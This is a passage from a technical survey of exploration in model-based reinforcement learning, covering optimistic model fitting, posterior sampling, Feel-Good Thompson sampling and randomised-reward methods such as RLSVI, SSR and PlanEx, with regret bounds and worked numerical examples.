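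The weight $\alpha$ is 0.0001 in all tasks, and performance collapsed at 0.1. In the theory, $\alpha$ multiplies the reward while the log-likelihood is averaged over all $t$ steps, so the reward's weight relative to the total log-likelihood is $w_t=\alpha t$. In the two-route example, an agent switches routes when this weight reaches 8.1, which would take 81,000 episodes with $\alpha=0.0001$. That figure does not apply to the deep version, which rescales its advantages. But the theory also requires $\alpha$ to shrink to zero, and Mete, Sheikh and colleagues concede that a constant is probably too simple.

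The main test was Atari100K, a set of 26 video games with about two hours of play each, using ten random seeds for DreamerV3 and five for STORM. The optimistic loss raised DreamerV3's mean score from 97 to 153 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly 54 of the 55 points gained. In Krull, the gain came from a few very good runs, and the median score fell from 8,955 to 7,215. The gain in Up N Down is more reliable, as the median rose from 14,185 to 51,325, but that game gives frequent rewards. DreamerV3 did better with the loss in 14 games and worse in 11. STORM's mean rose only from 76 to 81 per cent.

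The results on sparse rewards are mixed.

| Task | Base agent | Mean without the loss | Mean with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | DreamerV3 | 894 | 1,676 |
| Private Eye | STORM | 116 | 2,120 |
| Freeway | DreamerV3 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | STORM | 0 | 6.4 |
| Acrobot, sparse reward | DreamerV3 | 8.4 | 34.6 |
| Cartpole swing-up, sparse reward | DreamerV3 | 664 | 747 |

Every agent had a median score of 100 on Private Eye, where a human scores about 69,600. The median run on Freeway still scored 0. The score on Acrobot improved fourfold, but the maximum is 1,000. The loss adds little training time, raising it from 115 to 138 minutes for DreamerV3 and from 170 to 178 for STORM.

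### The search that remains

None of these methods needs an uncertainty estimate, but all of them except SLBO still have to search over models and policies together. Scoring even one model requires planning in it. *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (2023), for example, computes the optimal value by value iteration. The index for finite problems needs a separate maximisation for every policy, and with ten states and four actions there are about a million policies.

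The search is as hard in the worst case as optimistic planning. In a linear bandit with Gaussian noise of variance 1, maximising over the unknown vector $\theta$ gives a closed formula for the score of an action $x$. Divided by the weight, it is

$$\hat\theta^\top x+\frac w2\,x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x.$$

The bonus is now the squared uncertainty instead of the uncertainty. Maximising it over a cube is still the maximum cut problem, so it is NP-hard.

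Gradient steps avoid the exact search but can stop at the wrong pair. Suppose the agent on the two routes has a weight of 10 and a policy that takes the risky route with probability $q$. The score,

$$10\,\bigl(0.5+q(p-0.5)\bigr)+4\log p+6\log(1-p),$$

has one peak at $q=1$, $p=0.63$ and a lower one at $q=0$, $p=0.4$. At the lower peak the policy never takes the risky route, even in imagination, so the reward bias does not affect $p$.

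The order of the updates can affect which peak the agent reaches. If it starts at $q=0.5$ and fits the model first, $p$ rises to 0.52. The risky route then looks better than the safe one, and the agent climbs to the higher peak. If it improves the policy first, while $p$ is still 0.4, $q$ falls to 0 and the agent stays on the safe route. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues leave the convergence of their gradient method to future work.

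## Posterior sampling: planning in one randomly drawn model

Every method so far makes the agent optimistic by searching over models, adding controls, adding a bonus or biasing the fit. Posterior sampling does not require optimism. The agent starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it to a posterior as data arrive. At the start of each episode it draws one model from the posterior, calls an ordinary planning oracle once to find the best policy in that model, and follows this policy until the episode ends.

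Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for comparing two unknown probabilities, and Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a regret bound for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. They point out that the agent picks each policy with the probability that it is the best one, given the data.

In the two-route example, a uniform prior and four successes in ten tries give a posterior for the risky route's success rate with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The agent takes the risky route only when the drawn rate exceeds 0.5, which happens with a probability of 27 per cent, so it waits 3.6 episodes on average for its first new try. A success raises the chance of another try to 39 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 19 per cent. At the true rate of 0.7, the agent loses about 5 in total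 before it settles on the risky route, compared with 200 over a thousand episodes for a greedy agent. If the true rate were 0.3, it would try the risky route about 34 times in a thousand episodes and lose about 7.

### Why the draw need not be optimistic

Write $P$ for the true dynamics, $P^k$ for the drawn ones and $V_P^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under $P$. The loss in episode $k$ splits into two parts:

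$$V_P^{\pi^*}-V_P^{\pi^k}=\bigl(V_P^{\pi^*}-V_{P^k}^{\pi^k}\bigr)+\bigl(V_{P^k}^{\pi^k}-V_P^{\pi^k}\bigr).$$

An optimistic agent makes the first bracket negative or zero in every episode. Under posterior sampling, this bracket is the best achievable value in the true model minus the best achievable value in the drawn model. It can have either sign, but its average is zero because, given the data, both models follow the posterior distribution. On average, only the second bracket remains, which compares the planned and real values of the policy the agent runs.

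In the two-route example, the true value of the better route and the value predicted by the plan both average 0.524 over the posterior, so they cancel. The chosen route's true value averages 0.477, because the agent takes the risky route 27 per cent of the time and that route has a mean success rate of only 0.417. The expected loss in the next episode is therefore 0.047.

The rest of the proof resembles the one for optimistic planning. The simulation lemma bounds the second bracket by the model errors along the agent's path, and a confidence set limits those errors. This set contains the drawn model with the same probability as the true one. Because the set is used only in the proof, a wide set weakens the bound but doesn't change what the agent does, whereas UCRL2's wide set led its agent to try a bad route thousands of times.

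For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T=KH$ steps, Osband and colleagues prove a Bayesian regret bound of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithmic factors. It holds for any prior, as long as the environment is drawn from that prior. In their simulations, posterior sampling had much lower regret than UCRL2.

### The best rate in finite problems

The bound of Osband and colleagues is larger than the best possible one by a factor that includes $\sqrt S$. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, removed that factor, but their proof needs a prior that treats the transitions from each state-action pair as independent. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a rate of order

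$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}$$

up to logarithms for any prior, including one in which data about one state change the agent's beliefs about all the others. This is the best possible rate when the dynamics may differ from step to step.

The difficulty was that the drawn dynamics $P^k$ and the values $V^k$ planned in them come from the same draw. A confidence bound for one fixed set of values is narrow, but a bound that covers all possible values costs the factor $\sqrt S$. Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies $\hat p$ and split the error at each step into three terms:

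$$(P^k-P)V^k=(P^k-\hat p)V^k+(\hat p-P)V^*+(\hat p-P)(V^k-V^*).$$

The terms $(P^k-\hat p)V^k$ and $(\hat p-P)V^*$ each pair a model with its own optimal values. Those values are fixed once the model is fixed, so the narrow bound applies to the true model. It also applies to the drawn model, because the two models have the same distribution. Only the term with $V^k-V^*$ needs the wide bound. Goo and Hong show that the variance of $V^k-V^*$ is small whenever the model errors and the regret are small. The extra $\sqrt S$ therefore affects only a term of order $S^2AH^2$, which grows with $K$ only through logarithms.

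That term still matters early on. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps, it is the larger of the two until about 80,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof also assumes exact draws and exact planning.

### Eluder dimension

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless for a robot with continuous states. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) replaces the number of states with two measures of the model class, the Kolmogorov dimension and the eluder dimension. The Kolmogorov dimension $d_K$ measures how fast the number of models needed to approximate the whole class grows as the approximation gets finer. For a smooth class with $d$ free parameters, it is about $d$.

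The other measure is the eluder dimension $d_E$, which the regret bound of Wang and colleagues also uses. For its exact definition, call a new state-action pair $x$ dependent on earlier pairs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ at scale $\epsilon$ if any two models $f$ and $g$ in the class with

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|f(x_i)-g(x_i)\|^2\le\epsilon^2$$

also satisfy $\|f(x)-g(x)\|\le\epsilon$. In other words, models that nearly agree on the earlier pairs must nearly agree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no pair is dependent on those before it, at some scale no smaller than the chosen precision.

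A class of functions on 1,000 points might contain the zero function and, for each point, a function that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Predicting 0 everywhere is nearly always right, so passive prediction is easy. But an agent looking for the 1 may have to check every point, and the eluder dimension is 1,000. For a model that is linear in $d_\phi$ features and predicts $d_s$ state coordinates, the eluder dimension is of order $d_\phi d_s$, up to logarithms.

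The Bayesian regret bound is of order $\mathbb E[L]\sqrt{d_Kd_ET}$, plus a similar term if the rewards are unknown. The proof shows that the models still in the confidence set can disagree by more than $\epsilon$ on at most $(4\beta/\epsilon^2+H)\,d_E$ steps, where $\beta$ is the squared radius of the set. It uses this count where proofs for linear models use the elliptical potential lemma. The factor $L$ bounds how fast the optimal future value changes with the expected next state, and it can itself depend strongly on the horizon.

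For the kernelised nonlinear regulator (KNR), both dimensions are of order $d_\phi d_s$, so the square-root term is of order $d_\phi d_s\sqrt T$. Osband and Van Roy also describe an optimistic version with a similar bound that holds in the worst case, but they say it is intractable even with an approximate planner.

### Gaussian process priors

With a kernel, the information gain $\gamma_T$ replaces the dimension in the regret bound. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, use confidence intervals whose width is the model's uncertainty multiplied by a factor of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. The uncertainties along the agent's path add up to about $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$, so the bound is of order $L\gamma_T\sqrt T$. It applies only to priors that put all their weight on functions of limited size, which excludes Gaussian processes. Their separate bound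 for a Gaussian process prior grows exponentially with the information gain from one episode.

Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, improve this to order

$$H\sqrt{(d_s+d_a)\,\gamma_T\,T\log T},$$

where $d_a$ is the number of action coordinates and $\gamma_T$ is now the average information gain of the agent's own data. They avoid the extra $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ because, given the data, the true function and the drawn one are both Gaussian with the same mean and variance at every point. On a finite grid of points, the largest difference between them, measured in standard deviations, grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the grid's size. A technique called chaining controls what happens between grid points, and it needs much less smoothness than earlier proofs did.

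Another problem is that the Gaussian noise can push the state anywhere, and on an unbounded region the maximum information gain grows in proportion to $T$. Flynn and colleagues therefore prove that, with high probability, every state the agent visits is within a distance of order $\sqrt{(d_s+d_a)\log T}$ of the origin.

For a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\nu$ and $d=d_s+d_a$ inputs, the bound grows like $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$, which is slower than $T$ for every $\nu>0$, whereas LC3's worst-case bound grows more slowly than $T$ only when $\nu>d/2$. But the improvement is small in high dimensions. For a simulated humanoid with 88 inputs and $\nu=5/2$, the exponent is 0.973, so halving the bound on the average loss takes about $10^{11}$ times as much data.

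The bound also grows roughly like $1/\sigma$ as the noise level $\sigma$ falls. In Flynn and colleagues' navigation test, $\sigma$ is 0.001, and the bound is far above the largest possible regret. The measured regret still followed the predicted growth rates closely, and it was lower for smoother kernels. Flynn and colleagues drew the true dynamics from the agent's own prior, as the theory requires.

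In *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025) study noise-free dynamics. Their agent models rewards and transitions jointly, so data about one can inform the other, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma(T)}$, where $\Gamma$ measures the complexity of the joint model. They assume value functions are twice differentiable with bounded slope and curvature. Optimal value functions often have kinks where the best action changes, so the assumption excludes many tasks.

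### When the environment is one the prior thinks unlikely

If the prior gives an environment probability $q$, the regret there is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $q$, a bound that can be very large. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) shows how large the regret can be in a one-step task. The prior is uniform over $N$ models, and action 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 in all of them. Action 2 has a mean reward of 1 in one model and at most 0.4 in the others. Suppose the model with reward 1 is true.

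The agent takes action 2 only if it draws that one model, which has probability $1/N$. Otherwise it takes action 1, which has the same mean reward in every model, so the agent learns nothing and the posterior stays uniform. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is at least $0.5\,T(1-1/N)^T$, which is about 18,400 when $N=T=100{,}000$. An optimistic agent would take action 2 in the first round.

This is reasonable under the prior, because action 1 is right in all but one of the $N$ models, and an agent that tested action 2 immediately would lose at least 0.1 in each of those models. Posterior sampling explores an option with the probability that the agent assigns to it being the best, but a worst-case analysis must also cover cases where those probabilities are wrong.

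### Inflating the posterior

Many worst-case proofs therefore rely on partial optimism, meaning a constant chance that the drawn model is optimistic, which Kargin and colleagues proved for linear-quadratic control. In the two-route example, the drawn rate exceeds the true 0.7 only 2 per cent of the time. Doubling the draw's standard deviation raises this to about 15 per cent, but if the true rate were 0.3, the agent would then need roughly four times as many tries to give up on the risky route.

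In a linear bandit with $d$ features, the estimate at the worst action can be wrong by about $\sqrt d$ times the uncertainty $u$. A posterior draw changes the prediction at any one action by only about $u$, so the proofs cover a version of the algorithm that multiplies the posterior's standard deviation by $\sqrt d$. The drawn vector then lies about $\sqrt d$ times further from the estimate, and the regret bound rises from order $d\sqrt T$ to $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. With 100 features the bound is ten times larger, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes a hundred times as many rounds.

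*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) shows how much the variance can have to be inflated for a proof to work. Its agent has no dynamics model and draws the value of each action from a Gaussian with variance $64H^3/(n+1)$ after $n$ visits. With $H = 20$ steps, the standard deviation stays above 20, the highest value any policy can have, until about 1,280 visits. The worst-case regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, a factor of $H$ above the lower bound. Goo and Hong note that two model-based methods for finite problems reach the best worst-case rate, but only by changing the draw, either by adding optimism or by using a high quantile of the posterior.

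Another way to avoid long waits is to redraw the model. In *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, Kone and Jamieson (2026) draw models from an inflated posterior until they find one in which the currently best policy is not optimal, then collect data that would distinguish that model from the fitted one. On the two routes, without inflation, finding such a model takes 3.6 draws on average, and no episodes pass between draws. They aim to identify the best policy quickly, so they do not count the reward lost along the way.

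### Adding optimism to the posterior

Zhang's remedy changes the shape of the posterior instead of its width. Feel-Good Thompson sampling multiplies each model's weight by $e^{\lambda v}$ for every past round, where $v$ is the highest reward the model predicts for that round, capped at a constant. In the example with $N$ models, the true model predicts 1 and the others 0.5, so after $t$ rounds its weight relative to each of them has grown by a factor of at least about $e^{\lambda t/2}$, even if the agent has never tried action 2. With $N=T=100{,}000$ and $\lambda=1/\sqrt T$, the true model has half the total weight after about 7,300 rounds. By then the agent has lost at most about 3,600, compared with at least 18,400 for plain sampling.

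In a fixed environment, the first bracket of the loss, the true optimum minus the planned value, no longer averages to zero, but the added term keeps it small. Zhang proves worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{AT\log N}$ for $A$ actions and $N$ candidate reward functions, which matches the lower bound, and of order $d\sqrt T$ in $d$-dimensional linear bandits. The result for multi-step tasks covers only deterministic transitions.

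Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, extend the method to random transitions in an algorithm called MOPS. It gives a model $M$, with dynamics $P_M$, reward function $R_M$ and optimal value $V_M$, a weight proportional to

$$p_0(M)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum\bigl[\gamma V_M-\eta\,(R_M(s,a)-r)^2+\eta'\log P_M(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior, the sum runs over past rounds, and $\gamma$, $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are constants. The exponent is close to the score that MEX maximises, but MOPS draws a model at random with these weights instead of taking the best one. On the two routes, if the total weight on the value is 10, the chance of taking the risky route rises from 27 to 55 per cent.

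The analysis depends on a decoupling coefficient, which bounds a drawn model's error on the path planned in it, given its error on paths planned in other, independent draws. The agent's data come from such other draws, so if the coefficient is small, a model that fits the data well cannot have a large error on its own planned path. Agarwal and Zhang prove that MOPS then needs few samples to find a good policy. Their examples include the KNR, linear problems and mixtures of known simulators. They assume that the model class contains the true model and that the agent has a planning oracle.

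The oracle needs much more computation than in plain posterior sampling, because the weight of every candidate includes its optimal value $V_M$. A sampler that examines 1,000 candidates for each draw needs 1,000 plans per episode instead of one. Large constants put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring models, so an exact sampler that worked for all constants could also solve MEX's maximisation, which is NP-hard in the worst case.

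Another drawback of the added term is that it makes a Gaussian process's posterior non-Gaussian. Flynn and colleagues suggest this approach for obtaining a worst-case version of their bound but do not prove it.

### What a draw costs

Drawing a model exactly is easy in a finite problem, where standard formulas give the posterior for each state-action pair. It is also easy in a KNR with a Gaussian prior, where the posterior over the unknown matrix is Gaussian.

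A draw from a Gaussian process is a whole function, and the planner needs its value at every point the plan might reach. A grid with 20 values for each of four inputs has 160,000 points. The covariance matrix for the function's values at those points has about 26 billion entries, and factorising it takes about $10^{15}$ operations, which the agent would have to repeat as its data change. On a continuous domain, no finite grid gives the exact function. In their experiments, Flynn and colleagues replace the process with a weighted sum of 1,000 random features, which turns the model into a KNR.

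This makes draws fast to compute, but can understate the uncertainty. A sum of 1,000 features has 1,000 unknown weights per state coordinate, so a few thousand varied transitions with little noise can determine the sum everywhere, including in regions without data, where the original Gaussian process would stay uncertain.

For a neural network, the posterior over its weights has no usable formula. Agarwal and Zhang name two practical substitutes, ensembles and Langevin sampling. With an ensemble, the agent picks one of the networks at random in each episode. Suppose an agent on the two routes has five networks, each drawn exactly from the posterior. The probability that none of them favours the risky route is $0.726^5$, or 20 per cent. The agent then always takes the safe route, gets no data that would change the networks, and loses 200 over a thousand episodes. This failure adds 40 to its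 average loss, compared with a total of only about 5 for exact sampling. The agent needs 15 networks to bring the probability of this failure below 1 per cent.

Langevin sampling trains a single network but adds noise to each gradient step,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\epsilon\nabla U(\theta)+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\theta$ are the weights, $U$ is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. With small steps and a long enough run, $\theta$ behaves like a draw from the posterior. How long is enough depends on the shape of the posterior. The Feel-Good posterior on the two routes, with a total weight of 10, has one peak at 0.4 and another at 0.63. The dip between them is shallow, about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, so the noise crosses it easily. With a hundred times as much data and weight the dip is 20 deep, and a crossing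 takes of the order of $e^{20}$, or 500 million, times longer. A sampler that started at 0.4 would stay there and the agent would behave greedily.

The proof of the Bayesian guarantee also bounds the effect of sampling from an approximate posterior. Suppose that the probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the sampler and the exact posterior. The first bracket of the loss then averages at most $H\varepsilon$ instead of zero. The probability that the confidence set misses the drawn model also rises by at most $\varepsilon$, which adds up to another $H\varepsilon$. The regret bound therefore grows by at most $2H\varepsilon K$, and it keeps its $\sqrt K$ form only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and episodes of 20 steps, the bound grows by up to 0.4 per episode. The calculation guarantees nothing when the sampler picks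 one of five networks, because a continuous posterior gives any finite set of models probability zero, so $\varepsilon = 1$.

### Calibrated for one step, wrong over a trajectory

Curi and colleagues found that their method, H-UCRL, explored better than sampling from an ensemble. They explained that an ensemble can be calibrated for one-step predictions and still be a poor posterior over whole trajectories. Calibration concerns each state and action separately, so it does not determine how errors at different states are correlated, and a plan's value depends on the sum of those errors.

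Suppose a plan has ten steps and the uncertainty at each one adds a standard deviation of 0.1 to the predicted return. If the errors at the ten steps are perfectly correlated, the return has a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, it is 0.32. The two posteriors are equally well calibrated at every step. But if the agent tries the plan only when its predicted return is at least 0.5 above the mean, a draw from the first posterior meets that threshold 31 per cent of the time and a draw from the second only 6 per cent.

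Some of the difficulty remains even with a perfect posterior. Suppose a corridor has ten gates, each permanently open or shut with even odds, and a reward of 1 at the end, while a safe route is worth 0.5. A drawn model has all ten gates open with probability 1/1,024, so an agent that samples exactly waits about a thousand episodes before it enters the corridor. H-UCRL would enter immediately, because its controls can open every gate in the plan at once. An ensemble of five networks has a 99.5 per cent chance of containing no network with all the gates open, in which case the agent never enters. In the rare environment where the gates are all open, which is Zhang's example with $N=1{,}024$, exact sampling is slow but eventually enters the corridor.

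Recent work has mostly avoided the ensemble instead of repairing it. Flynn and colleagues draw functions that are consistent across the whole state space, because the kernel determines how errors at different states are correlated. The joint model of Bayrooti and colleagues also includes the correlation between errors in the dynamics and errors in the reward. In a separate 2025 paper, Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok made the draws from such a joint model optimistic but, as Flynn and colleagues point out, gave no regret bound. These methods all depend on a kernel that suits the task, and none shows how to draw a neural network whose errors are correlated in the same way.

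## Planning with randomised rewards

Reward randomisation replaces the reward bonus with random noise scaled to the uncertainty. The agent draws the noise once per episode, before it plans. The noise can make an uncertain route look better or worse than the data suggest, and the agent tries the route when it looks better. The method needs no search over models, extra controls or posterior over models, but it does need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to scale the noise.

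In the two-route example, the fitted value of the risky route is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.155. If the agent adds Gaussian noise with that standard deviation, the risky route beats the safe one whenever the noise exceeds 0.1. This happens 26 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent under posterior sampling, so the agent takes just under four episodes on average to try the risky route again. If the true success rate were 0.3 and successes arrived at that rate, the agent would take the risky route about 30 times in a thousand episodes and lose about 6 units of reward. The two methods behave almost identically with one uncertain step, but they differ in long episodes, where the noise at different steps can add up or cancel.

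### Randomised value functions

The idea comes from methods without a dynamics model. In 2016 Osband, Van Roy and Wen proposed randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI). It works backwards from the last step, fits the values at each step to the data by linear regression and adds Gaussian noise to the fitted coefficients. In a finite problem this amounts to planning in the fitted model with noise in the reward:

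$$\tilde Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}\tilde Q_{h+1}(s',a')+\tau(s,a)\,z_{h,s,a}.$$

Here $\hat p$ stands for the observed frequencies, $\tau(s,a)$ shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits, and the $z_{h,s,a}$ are independent standard Gaussian draws. The agent takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q_h$ in each state.

The noise at a late step affects the values of all earlier steps, so a lucky draw can send the agent on a long trip to an uncertain place. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a problem of size $N$ in which such an agent learns the best policy in at most $2N$ episodes on average. An optimistic agent also needs a number of episodes proportional to $N$, so randomisation has no advantage there. The paper argues for randomisation in larger problems, where optimistic planning is too hard to compute.

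Osband and Van Roy (2017) argue in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that practical optimistic methods waste data because they raise the value estimate at each state-action pair separately. In the earlier ten-step plan, where each step has an independent uncertainty of 0.1, bonuses of that size add up to 1, while independent noise of the same size gives the return its correct standard deviation, 0.32.

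However, a worst-case bound also has to cover environments in which all ten errors have the same sign and add up to 1. This requires either larger noise or correlated draws at different steps.

### The price of independent draws

Suppose the agent needs a bonus of $b$ at each of $H$ steps to be sure of an optimistic plan, for a total of $Hb$. If it instead adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$ at each step, the total noise has standard deviation $\sqrt H\,\tau$. A Gaussian draw lies at least one standard deviation above its mean with a probability of 16 per cent, so the total noise exceeds $Hb$ with that probability when $\tau = \sqrt H\,b$. With 20 steps, the standard deviation of the noise at each step has to be about 4.5 times the bonus it replaces.

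Random transitions increase the amount of noise the agent needs. If a step leads to any of $S$ states with equal probability, a plan's value averages over $S$ independent draws of the noise. This reduces the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt S$, while the bonus the agent needs stays the same. In a finite problem, the agent can make up for this and for the effect of the horizon $H$ by enlarging the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$.

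In 2019, Russo proved the first worst-case bound for RLSVI in finite problems. Agrawal, Chen and Jiang improved it in 2021 by clipping the planned values. *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2021) then reached the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a single draw per episode. The table gives the leading term of each bound over $T=KH$ steps, and the factor in front of $\sqrt{AT}$ for ten states and 20 steps per episode.

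| Analysis | Noise | Leading term | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo | Independent draws | $H^{5/2}S^{3/2}\sqrt{AT}$ | 57,000 |
| Agrawal, Chen and Jiang | Independent draws | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | 4,000 |
| Xiong and colleagues, simple noise | One draw | $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$ | 280 |
| Xiong and colleagues, variance-based noise | One draw | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 63 |

In 2020, Zanette and colleagues extended the analysis of RLSVI to linear problems with $d$ features. Their bound is of order $d^2H^2\sqrt T$, compared with $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for LSVI-UCB, which uses a bonus. With 100 features and 20 steps, the bound for random noise is about 45 times larger. The extra $\sqrt d$ in this ratio has the same cause as the one for inflated posteriors.

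### One draw per episode

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, Single Seed Randomization (SSR), replaces all the draws $z_{h,s,a}$ with one standard Gaussian number $z_k$ for the whole episode, so the noise has the same sign at every state and step and cannot cancel. The agent plans with a bonus of random size on everything uncertain when $z_k$ is positive, and with a penalty when it is negative.

Their simpler choice of noise has a standard deviation of

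$$\tau(s,a)=H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2HSAk^2)}{n+1}}+\frac{H}{n+1}$$

after $n$ visits. The other choice replaces $H$ in the main term with the standard deviation of the next state's planned value, which is usually much smaller. This is where the last factor of $\sqrt H$ in the table comes from.

With a constant probability, the planned values under either choice are at least the true optimal values at all states and steps simultaneously. Earlier analyses had proved this only for the start state. There is also a constant probability that the planned values are too low everywhere, and both facts are needed for the proof. An optimistic agent's planned value is never below the true optimum, so its errors all have the same sign and a proof can carry them from one step to the next. Random noise gives errors of either sign, so Xiong and colleagues bound the absolute error, using the optimistic draws for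 one side and the pessimistic draws for the other.

Noise can also push a planned value far outside its possible range. In Russo's analysis, planned values without clipping can be of order $H^{5/2}S$, about 18,000 for ten states and 20 steps, although no policy can earn more than 20. But if values are clipped at the true maximum, some fraction of the draws hits the limit wherever the true value is close to it, however much data the agent has. SSR instead clips the values at step $h$ to plus or minus $2(H-h+1)$, twice the highest possible total of the remaining rewards. A planned value can reach that limit only if the noise exceeds 1 at some step, which stops happening after order $H^2$ visits, up to logarithms.

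The guarantee becomes useful only after very many episodes. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps, the simpler noise has a standard deviation above 1, the largest possible reward, until the agent has visited a state-action pair about 10,000 times at a given step. The bound also contains a constant term, $H^4S^2A$, which exceeds the leading term of the variance-based version for about the first 13 billion episodes. SSR still did much better than RLSVI in a simulated "deep sea" problem, a common test of exploration. Xiong and colleagues say they aim to explain a method that practitioners already use, usually with the noise level as a tuning parameter, rather than to show that randomisation beats optimism in finite problems.

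### Taking the largest of several draws

Another remedy keeps the draws independent but takes several for each state-action pair and uses the largest. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball et al., 2020) applies it to UCRL2 and UCB-VI. The UCRL2 version adds noise to the rewards and to the vector of transition probabilities. The noisy vector may have negative entries or not sum to 1, which is harmless because the planner only multiplies the entries by the values of the next states. The UCB-VI version needs noise only in the rewards, because a transition error can change the value by at most a multiple of $H$.

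The noise has a standard deviation of twice the confidence width, so a single draw has a 31 per cent chance of exceeding that width. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps, there are 800 combinations of state, action and step. If the agent takes the largest of 31 draws for each combination, the chance that all 800 exceed their confidence widths is above 99 per cent, and the plan is optimistic in nearly every episode.

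The largest of 31 draws averages about two standard deviations, or four times the confidence width, so the noise acts as a rather large bonus of somewhat random size. The regret bound for the noisy UCRL2 is of order $HS\sqrt{SAT}$, which is larger than UCRL2's own bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$. The bound for the noisy UCB-VI is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, which is larger than UCB-VI's by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$.

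Pacchiano and colleagues also tried optimism with ensembles of neural networks, with each network replacing a draw. An optimistic agent can keep relying on the least accurate network, because large errors include large overestimates. Most of the experience it collects is then useless or harmful. After they made the agent less likely to exploit the weakest networks, their method matched the best model-based algorithms of the time on continuous control tasks.

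*Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Ishfaq, Cui et al., 2021) uses the same technique without a dynamics model. One perturbed estimate is optimistic with constant probability, and the largest of several is optimistic with high probability. In linear problems the regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the same as for LSVI-UCB.

### PlanEx

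Wang and Li take randomised rewards to problems with continuous states and a learned model. They wrote their paper in 2021 and published it in 2023. Their algorithm, PlanEx, is for the kernelised nonlinear regulator (KNR) with known rewards. In each episode, the agent takes four steps:

1. It computes the ridge estimate $W^k$ and the matrix $\Lambda_k$ from all past transitions.
2. For each step $h$, it draws a noise vector $\xi_h$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\tau_k^2\Lambda_k^{-1}$, where $\tau_k^2=H^3\beta_k/\sigma^2$.
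3. It sets the reward at step $h$ to $\max\{r(s,a)+\phi(s,a)^\top\xi_h,\;0\}$.
4. It calls the planning oracle once, for the model $W^k$ and the new rewards, and runs the resulting policy.

At a single state and action, the noise has standard deviation $\tau_k\,u_k(s,a)$, so it is large where the agent has little data. The agent draws the vectors before planning and keeps them fixed, so the oracle solves an ordinary planning problem with one model and one reward function. Unlike PC-MLP, PlanEx reuses the data from all past episodes.

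Wang and Li's regret bound is of order

$$(d_s+d_\phi)^{3/2}\,H^{7/2}\sqrt K$$

up to logarithms, for feature vectors no longer than $1/\sqrt H$. The growth with $K$ is the best possible, but the dependence on the horizon and on the dimensions is worse than for LC3, the optimistic planner. For the maze of Kakade and colleagues, the bound stays above the trivial value $HK$ until about 26 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 300,000 for LC3's bound. The paper reports no experiments, so whatever support PlanEx has comes from its proof.

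### Why one optimistic plan in six is enough

The proof starts from partial optimism, which means that in every episode where the confidence set contains the true model, the planned value $\tilde V^k$, including the noise, must be at least $V^{\pi^*}$ with probability at least 0.16. It remains to show why this is enough, given that the agent may plan too pessimistically in about five episodes out of six.

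As with posterior sampling, the loss $V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi^k}$ is the sum of $V^{\pi^*}-\tilde V^k$ and the overestimate $\tilde V^k-V^{\pi^k}$, where $\tilde V^k$ is the planned value. The simulation lemma bounds the overestimate. The first term depends on the optimal policy, which the agent may never run.

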